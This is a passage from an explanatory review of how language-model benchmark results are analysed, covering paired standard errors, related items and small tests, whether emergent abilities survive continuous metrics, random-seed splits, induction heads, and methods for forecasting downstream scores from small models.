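The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

Suppose model A gets 120 of 200 items right (60%) and model B gets 130 (65%). Their standard errors are 3.5 and 3.4 points. If we have only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.4²), or about 4.8 points. The 95% interval for B's gain runs from −4.5 to +14.5 points.

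A paired comparison is more precise because it uses the fact that both models answered the same items. Here is one way the 200 items could divide:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 105 | 15 |
| A wrong | 25 | 55 |

The 160 items on which the models agree cancel out. If d is the share of items on which they disagree (0.20) and g is the gain (0.05), then

paired standard error = √((d − g²) / n)

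This gives a gain of 3.1 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +11.2. The interval still includes zero, so we can't distinguish the gain from noise. Two equally good models would split 40 disagreements at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time.

The same five-point gain would be more convincing if the models disagreed on only 20 items and B got 15 of them right. The interval would then run from +0.7 to +9.3 points. Someone who has only the two overall scores cannot tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for developers to publish results for each item.

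Readers without item-level results can use Wang's rule of thumb, which is based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example above, that is 3.5 points, so a gain would have to reach about 7 points to be distinguishable from noise.

Part of the noise comes from the choice of items, and part from models answering the same item differently on different attempts. Averaging several answers per item reduces only the second part, but Wang found that this is usually the larger part in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 items, the gain needed for statistical significance for models that score about 50% is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

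Always taking the most likely token removes the second kind of noise with less computation than averaging repeated answers, but it can leave the total noise unchanged. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, it makes every item a certain pass or a certain failure. The total noise is the same as with one random answer per item, but all of it now comes from the choice of items, so averaging repeated answers can't reduce it.

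A tester planning a new benchmark needs a stricter standard, because the test will miss a real gain that is just large enough to be significant about half the time. Miller calculates the smallest gain that a test would detect 80% of the time. For two models whose results are moderately correlated, a test with 198 items can detect a gain of 13.2 points with one answer per item, or 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 1,000 items, even if the answers add no noise.

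### Related items and small tests

These formulas assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or generate many variants of one problem. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school maths problems from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

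1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. In this case m is 10 and ρ is about 0.74, so the 100 problems are worth only about 13 independent ones. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. There, 40 tasks from two projects were worth about 26 chosen at random.

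A score of zero is also less informative when test items are related. If a model gets either all or none of a template's variants right, failing 100 items built from ten templates is equivalent to failing ten independent items. Success rates of up to 26% remain plausible, compared with up to 3% for 100 independent items.

The usual confidence interval is also unreliable on small tests. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve around the true rate, which is a poor approximation when there are few items or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model scores exactly zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width, as if it were certain that the model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a real 20-question benchmark, where other intervals extended beyond the possible range of scores. In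 the paper's simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval is a correction designed for right-or-wrong data, and after 0 successes in 50 it runs from 0% to 7.1%. A simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. (The 5.8% in the earlier table is lower because it is a one-sided limit.)

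Miller recommends the usual interval for tests with many items, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of items. But they argue that there is little reason to keep it as the default, because the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. Small tests are also becoming more common as benchmarks move to difficult tasks that are expensive to write, which is one reason estimates of time horizons have wide intervals.

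### Too few models

A graph can show a cliff even when every score on it is exact. Here is an imaginary family whose score follows a smooth curve, 1 / (1 + (150/N)³), where N is the number of parameters in billions:

| Parameters (billions) | 8 | 62 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02% | 6.6% | 23% | 50% | 70% | 89% | 98% |

A developer who trained only PaLM's three sizes, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, would see scores of about 0%, 7% and 98%. More test questions would not show how scores change between those sizes, because nobody trained the models in between. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few models as a third source of apparent jumps, after the metric and the resolution of the test. With only one training run at each size, a graph also cannot show how much the score varies between runs.

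Large gaps in training compute between models do not explain every steep rise in scores. For example, GPT-3's addition score rose ninefold between two models whose training compute differed only about twofold. Wei argues that some abilities cannot be predicted even from models trained with half the compute. If so, testing models with smaller gaps in compute would help little with those abilities.

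Training more models is expensive, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 public models from 21 families. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute, so the paper replaced compute on the horizontal axis with a few general ability scores calculated from standard benchmarks. With more models filling the gaps between data points, some abilities that others had reported as emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Curves fitted only to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 accurately predicted the performance of the stronger models.

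Because the new horizontal axis is built from benchmark scores, a jump that affected many benchmarks at once would not show up on the graph. Ruan and colleagues partly address this by showing that, within each model family, the main ability score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But each family usually has only a handful of sizes, so this check also has gaps.

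## Do sudden jumps remain when scoring is continuous?

If a jump comes only from the metric, it should disappear under a continuous metric, where a small enough change in a model's probabilities always produces a small change in the score. Log-likelihood and the Brier score are continuous, while exact match and the multiple-choice grade are not. Schaeffer and colleagues made several jumps disappear by switching to continuous metrics. Other jumps have remained after the switch, in models ranging from a few layers to 32 billion parameters.

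### A threshold in the training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, is the largest of these experiments. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the cross-entropy loss on the training text. The three models' points fell on a single curve for each benchmark, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly when their losses were equal.

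On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from history to law), a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't show that the models got better at answering questions. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A is right on a quarter of the items and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every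 option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress, and the tested models reached those only after passing the threshold.

The same argument applies to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. Their graphs covered four tasks with two, two, four and five options. Du and colleagues suspect that the plotted Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, giving every option equal probability would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and only the largest model did better than that. Much of the smooth improvement would then be progress towards equal probabilities. This is a serious objection, but it depends on an unconfirmed suspicion about how the scores were plotted.

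Scores stay flat until the loss falls to 2.2, then climb gradually. The result supports the claim that some abilities are unpredictable, since one can't predict from the flat part of the curve where it will end. Because the climb is gradual, the result gives less support to the claim that these abilities arrive sharply.

The evidence also comes from only one group's models. Meta did not release intermediate checkpoints for its LLaMA models. Pythia, an open model family, has them, but its largest model never beats chance on MMLU. The continuous metrics covered only two multiple-choice exams, so weaker models may have had some of the knowledge but been unable to handle the format. However, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, improved from the start, which counts against that explanation. Du and colleagues think the four benchmarks where improvement came late are simply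 harder.

Plotting scores against training compute instead of loss moves points left or right but never up or down, so it cannot remove a flat stretch, though it does change where the stretch ends. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against compute, the three models no longer shared a curve on most tasks, so no single amount of compute marks the threshold. No single model size marks it either, since 6-billion-parameter models stayed near chance on the four late benchmarks after 250 billion tokens but improved with much longer training.

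The choice of horizontal axis also affects how steep the rise looks. Under the power law from Kaplan and colleagues, lowering the loss from 2.4 to 2.2 takes about 5.7 times as much compute, and lowering it from 2.2 to 2.0 multiplies the compute by another 6.7. Equal steps in loss therefore require roughly equal multiples of compute, so a graph against loss looks much like a graph against compute on a logarithmic axis. On a linear compute axis that ended at a loss of 2.0, the whole flat stretch would fit into the first 15% of the axis.

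The figure of 2.2 applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens.

### The same model, trained 200 times

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameter values and the random order in which it sees its training data. Most studies of model size use only one seed per size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues measured how much the random seed matters. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

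When results split like this, the choice of average determines whether a graph shows a jump. In a hypothetical example, a run that learns the task scores 95% and a run that fails scores 5%.

| Model size | Runs that learn the task | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 95% | 95% |

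The mean rises steadily, including from 41% at size 3 to 59% at size 4, but no individual model ever scores 41% or 59%. The median jumps from 5% to 95% between those sizes, although the only change was that the share of successful runs rose from 40% to 60%. A developer who trained one model of each size would see a single clean jump about half the time, and the size at which it appeared would depend on luck. In nearly all other cases, the score would fall at least once as size increased.

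Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. The most common score rose abruptly at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly. They also trained models to count from one number to another. As these models got wider, the mean score fell and then rose again. It fell because the chance of a successful run dipped, even though the successful runs kept improving.

So far these results use exact match, which could itself have created the two groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the models by the loss on the worst token:

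error = average over test items of the largest value of −ln(p) in the correct answer

Here p is the probability of each correct token, given the correct tokens before it. In the earlier example of 1053, the worst token had a probability of 0.2 for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one, so their errors are 1.61 and 0.92, whereas exact match gave both models zero. The measure is continuous even when a different digit becomes the worst one, because the two digits have the same loss at the point where they switch.

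Averaging the loss over tokens would hide failures on long answers. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 39 correct tokens and 0.01 to one other, the average loss is only 0.12, but the loss on the worst token is 4.6 and the answer will almost certainly be wrong.

The addition models still formed two groups under this measure, and when the researchers used the lowest token probability instead of its logarithm. The groups were less distinct for counting. The split in addition is better evidence than a split in exact-match scores, because neither measure multiplies small differences across 40 digits. Only some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers.

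The addition experiments also showed a real size threshold. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly when models reached three layers or, with depth fixed, two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use.) Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in grammar. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule, moving the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong one, moving the first auxiliary. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different results. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the wrong one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In one set of 80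 runs, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The six-layer models also split when scored by loss.

The evidence from larger language models is less direct. Training many of them from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and resumed training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's 80 restarts split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. The loss on MMLU answers also split, while the loss on the training text formed a single cluster. But guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means a model is not producing valid options. The split therefore mainly reflects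 whether a restart relearned the answer format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

### Sudden changes within one training run

Checkpoints from a single training run can be much closer together than separately trained models, so they show more precisely when a change happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the well-studied case of induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. For example, after "A B C A B", they raise the predicted probability of C.

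Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. This score has no pass/fail threshold, yet it changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed. The overall loss showed only a small bump. The researchers then changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. The abrupt change came earlier in models with more than one layer, and one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop. These results make it hard to attribute the jump to scoring.

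Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues found similar changes in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all 20 models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did.

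A jump in probability is not conclusive by itself. A language model computes a raw score for every token and then converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two plausible tokens, and the correct one's raw score rises evenly from 4 below its rival's to 4 above, in steps of 2. Its probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The conversion alone turns a steady rise into an S-shaped curve. (It does not explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because a steady rise in the raw score would be clearly visible from a starting point of 25%.)

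Baherwani and colleagues have other evidence that something changed inside the models. They recorded the attention patterns just after a jump, then imposed them on up to 16 attention heads in the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement. However, their tasks were elementary and each test used a single prompt. They report that the results also hold with several prompts.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change in a much smaller model, which had 3.6 million parameters and learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Across five seeds, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, mostly around steps 230 to 250. The variety of misspelled words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed, while the loss fell smoothly.

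Hong and Hong's measures are all based on the same kind of generated text, so the fact that they change together does not rule out an artefact of the metric, as the two researchers argue it does. The software generated the text by mostly taking the most likely character, and the researchers then labelled each word correct or incorrect. If "u" gradually overtakes every other character after "yo", the output switches suddenly from fragments to "you", and every statistic based on that output changes with it.

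In grokking, a model memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting them right. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The loss on new examples also drops sharply, so exact-match scoring does not cause the jump.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers who studied the internals of these networks found a more gradual process. The components that calculate the general rule grow steadily while test performance is still poor. Test performance jumps when these components become dominant and the memorising components disappear. The change in behaviour is therefore abrupt, but an internal measurement could have shown that it was coming. Grokking experiments typically use small datasets that the model sees many times, and Barez and colleagues caution that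 nobody has shown that the quantitative results of these experiments carry over to the training of large language models.

### Smooth totals, abrupt parts

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes an explanation for why models' overall loss falls so smoothly if they learn skills suddenly. In this account, the loss is a total over a very large number of skills, each of which a model either has or lacks, and models learn the most frequently useful skills first.

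*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives a short version of the mathematics. Rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and suppose that the frequency of skill i is proportional to i^−α, with α greater than 1. If a model has learned the first n skills, the loss that remains comes from all the others:

remaining loss ∝ (n+1)^−α + (n+2)^−α + … ≈ n^−(α−1) / (α−1)

The remaining loss follows a power law in n, the number of skills learned, even though the model learns each skill all at once. With α set to 2, the remaining loss is about 1/n, so a model with ten times as many skills has a tenth of the loss. Learning the 50th skill lowers the remaining loss by only about 2%, which would be hard to notice on a graph, even though the model goes from failure to success on text that depends on that skill.

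Both camps can therefore be right, because the same models can show a smooth curve in total loss and a step in one narrow skill. But the calculation shows only that abrupt improvements could add up to a smooth total. Many gradual improvements could produce the same curve.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* reports that the loss on a few individual tokens falls in a single drop as models grow. The loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes, perhaps because predicting them takes several skills. The paper warns that the single drops could be noise, since it had only one run at each size.

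Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden gains that a smooth loss curve might hide. They trained a three-layer model to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on each of 5,000 answer digits. When they grouped digits with similar loss curves, the groups corresponded to positions in the answer, such as hundreds or tens, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one.

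Training changes millions of parameters together, and any such change is a sum of movements in separate directions. The researchers next estimated how much each direction contributed to the change in each digit's loss, then grouped the digits again, one direction at a time. In the best group, 97% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 51% before. Breakthroughs came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss curve had flattened out, in 35.5% of the new groups and in none of the groups based on undivided losses.

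Barez and colleagues cite this study as evidence of sharp transitions in the losses on individual examples. That description is imprecise, because late breakthroughs appeared only after the researchers split those losses by direction. The 35.5% figure also counts groups by when their curves bent most, even if the bend was gentle. The study provides good evidence that distinct skills lie beneath a smooth curve, at least in small models, but weaker evidence that each skill is learned suddenly.

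A sharp change in performance can also come from gradual changes inside the model. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, many attention heads each gradually took on the behaviour of induction heads, and together they produced such a change. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) makes the related point that we can't tell from a jump on a task whether the model acquired one new computation or several partial ones.

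### What would prove each side wrong?

Some jumps do not come from the metric. Induction heads produce a jump in a measure computed only from losses, and the split between seeds remains under continuous scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues' published claim covers only some of the abilities reported as emergent. To show that the metric explains few of them, someone would have to re-examine those abilities using a continuous metric chosen in advance, compare the results with the score for guessing, and find that most of the jumps remain.

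To tell a real jump from a steep but gradual rise, researchers would also need models close together in size. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows that if the underlying quantity moves in small enough steps, any continuous score also moves in small steps. As researchers add intermediate models, a gradual rise will therefore break up into smaller and smaller steps, while a real jump will stay the same height.

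People who believe in emergence usually claim that an ability needs a certain model size and that small models can't be used to predict it. If even one seed succeeds at a smaller size, the proposed threshold is wrong. One correct forecast, made from small models and published in advance, would refute the claim of unpredictability for that ability.

A jump can also disappear for reasons unrelated to continuity. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal changes that precede the visible one. Du and colleagues' threshold passed a test of the metric on two exams, but they did not report how the threshold varies across seeds. Zhao and colleagues tested hundreds of seeds, but only on small models and partly retrained ones. A direct test would combine the metric and seed tests,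 using many full training runs at each of several closely spaced model sizes, which Zhao and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for large models.

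## Can log-likelihood predict the scores people care about?

A program with one missing bracket can match a working program in 199 of 200 tokens and still fail to run. A metric that scores the broken program at 99.5% doesn't help someone who needs working code. Log-likelihood could still help that person if it predicted when models will start to write whole programs that work.

Wei rejects partial credit for wrong sums but outlines a possible way to forecast exact-match scores, which is to predict a large model's loss from small models and then convert that loss into a score. Wei also notes that the loss on a task can be irregular. When models transliterated words into the phonetic alphabet, their loss had a large kink that would have been hard to predict.

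Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also objects that researchers may look for a smooth metric only after they notice a jump in the all-or-nothing score, which would be hindsight bias. This can happen because one of the best ways to discover a new ability is to release a model and see what people use it for, and they use it for tasks on which it succeeds. For some tasks, such as writing code, there is no obvious smooth metric.

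DeepMind raises this objection even though it counts against its own safety plan, which assumes that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. It supports this assumption partly with evidence about ordinary scores instead. In the literature on emergence, it found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% in one step. The two it describes are GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Both involved an increase in training compute of roughly ten times or more.

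For any task with a known answer, a tester can choose the log-likelihood of the correct answer as the metric before running the test. This makes it less open than most smooth metrics to the objection that the tester picked it after seeing the results. Experiments are needed to show whether it predicts the ordinary score.

### Forecasting in two stages

The usual method follows Wei's outline. In the first stage, a developer trains a series of small models, measures the log-likelihood they give to a benchmark's correct answers, and extends the trend to the compute planned for a large model. In the second stage, the developer fits an S-shaped curve that converts log-likelihood into accuracy:

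accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(k × (loss − m)))

Here the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, and g is the score for guessing. The constant m is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between g and a perfect score, and k sets how steep the curve is.

In this imaginary example, the loss falls by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in compute, g is 25%, k is 10 and m is 1.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
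|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.4 | 26% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.3 | 29% |
| 10²¹ | 1.2 | 34% |
| 10²² | 1.1 | 45% |
| 10²³ | 1.0 | 63% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.9 | 80% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.8 | 91% |

A developer with only the first two models could easily extend the loss column. The accuracy column is harder to extend, because many S-curves pass close to 26% and 29%. The second stage therefore needs some models whose accuracy is already partway up the curve.

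*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for Llama 3. Meta fitted the first stage to small models trained with up to 10²² operations. For the second stage, it added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. It then forecast how the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, would score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. The forecast was only slightly too low, although this model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest training run in the first stage.

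This was an impressive extrapolation, but it did not involve a new ability. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Meta's second stage also used models that could already answer many of the questions.

### Going straight from compute to the score

OpenAI's own forecast for GPT-4, made before Meta's, had no log-likelihood stage. It fitted a power law directly to success rates on HumanEval's programming problems:

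−(average of ln(success rate)) = a × C^−b

C is training compute, and a and b are positive constants. OpenAI fitted a and b using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, so it couldn't have adjusted them to fit the result. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were accurate for all but the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

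Because very low success rates are difficult or impossible to measure, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which are the ones where a sudden new ability would have shown up.

The quantity it predicted also differs from the usual score, because averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to problems that the model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its usual score is 45.5%, but its average logarithm is the same as that of a model that solves both problems 9.5% of the time.

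Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied the direct approach to ordinary accuracy. Their formula is

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On a four-option test, the correction turns 25% into 0 and 40% into 0.2. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 40%, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute should score 58%, 75% and 86%. This is the exact-match formula from earlier with compute in place of the number of parameters, and it gives an S-shaped curve without a separate second stage.

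The researchers, who work at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted several formulas to the runs that used less compute and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for the two-stage method with an S-curve as its second stage and 6.7% with a straight line. In another table in the paper, which covers twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error is larger, at 4.7%, so its advantage may be smaller than this comparison suggests. Its error ranged from 0.5 percentage points on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K's school maths problems.

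Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-stage method's larger errors on compounding. In the imaginary example above, suppose the loss at 10²³ operations turns out to be 0.95 instead of 1.0. The 5% error in the first stage then becomes an error of 9 percentage points in accuracy, before adding any error in the S-curve.

The direct method can't forecast a rise in accuracy that has not begun, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Lower scores were too noisy to use. Log-likelihood can improve while accuracy is still at chance, which is the best reason to keep the intermediate stage.

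### Rival options

The second stage of a two-stage forecast assumes that models with the same log-likelihood on the correct answers get about the same number of items right. On a single multiple-choice item, this can be false. Here are two imaginary models answering the same question:

| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Log-likelihood | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | −1.20 | 0.70 | Wrong |
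| B | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | −1.20 | 0.66 | Right |

Two models can both give the correct option a probability of 0.3 on a four-option question, yet only one gets it right. Model A gets it wrong because it gives one wrong option 0.4, while model B gets it right because it gives each of the three wrong options less than 0.3. If the four options share all the probability, a model is always right when the correct one has more than half of it and always wrong when it has less than a quarter. In between, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options.

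*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It calculated how closely each item's score followed training compute within a family, at each step from log-likelihood to accuracy.

On ARC Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of items. This log-likelihood uses the option's probability among everything the model could write. Dividing that probability by the total for the listed options reduced the share of items with such a high correlation to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Converting it to a Brier score made little difference, so although a Brier score can make a jump look smooth, it does not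 restore the correlation with compute.

The division makes prediction harder because, as with the OPT models, the wrong options often become more likely too. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.03 and the wrong options 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, with the rest of the probability on text that is not an option. A larger model gives the correct option 0.30 and the wrong options 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. The correct option is now ten times as likely, but its share of the four options' total probability falls from 43% to 38%, and the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

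Averaging over many items does not necessarily solve the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the correct option, so the effects may not cancel out. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every item. They have not shown that this works, and for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

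Their correlations describe single items, though, and most forecasts are about a whole benchmark. In Krajewski and colleagues' models, which all had the same kind of training, an S-curve relating log-likelihood to benchmark accuracy explained more than 95% of the variation. Wrong answer options make individual items hard to forecast, but average accuracy can remain fairly regular within one series of models.

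### Answers with many correct wordings

When a model writes out its answer instead of picking from a short list, there may be countless correct answers. A maths solution, for example, can take different routes and use different words. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict scores from the probability of just one correct answer, the reference solution that comes with the benchmark. They tested eight sizes of Pythia on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

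The probability that models assigned to the reference solution predicted the success rate of the model trained with the most compute about as well as compute did. On GSM8K, its formula was also much more stable, as the fitted constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. With compute as the predictor, the constants settled only once the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute. On MATH, however, compute gave the more stable formula.

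The formula is stable, but it takes the large model's probability for the reference solution as its input, so a developer forecasting a score before training would have to predict that probability too. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also don't know why the probability of one solution out of so many predicts the score so well, or whether it would still do so if developers trained models to do well on this measure.

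### How often are the trends regular?

Successful forecasts can make scores look more predictable than they are if researchers choose benchmarks with tidy trends. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how accuracy changed as the models' loss on general text fell. Accuracy improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or jumped.

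Small changes in method altered the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. For a given loss, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to do better when it was measured on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer options.

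The 39% figure comes from one set of models and concerns loss on general text, which is a cruder predictor than the log-likelihood of a benchmark's own answers. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also describes mixed results across the wider literature. It adds that loss corresponds well to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even when the model's architecture changes.

Averages are easier to predict than single tasks. DeepMind cites the same 46-task study, in which a forecast of the average error over 17 tasks came within 1 percentage point of the true value and used 20 times less compute than the target model. Such a forecast is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model will be better overall, but much less useful to a government worried about one dangerous ability.

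### Locating a jump before it happens

Forecasting is hardest when every available model is still at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this case by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task. The fine-tuned models rose above chance earlier in their original training than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples made the rise begin earlier still.

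They described this with two formulas:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Accuracy stays at a floor, B, until the loss on the original training text falls to E, and then rises with slope A. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. After fitting the formulas to many fine-tuned small models, the researchers set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which they predict accuracy will start to rise in models with no fine-tuning.

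They fitted the formulas to a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks they tried, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer.

An error of 0.1 can still matter. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much compute. This is a large margin compared with how far ahead the method could see:

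| Benchmark | Compute of the first model above chance, relative to the largest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Wei had argued that some abilities are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Snell and colleagues forecast across a slightly larger gap on most of these benchmarks, but they predicted only where scores begin to rise, not how high they will go. They note that their method falls far short of the thousandfold compute gap in OpenAI's forecast, which covered problems that the smaller models could already sometimes solve.

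They also made a forecast that nobody has tested. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded 0.16% of the time. They estimated that a larger model of the same design would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing this would require training a much larger Llama 2.

### Following an expert's solution

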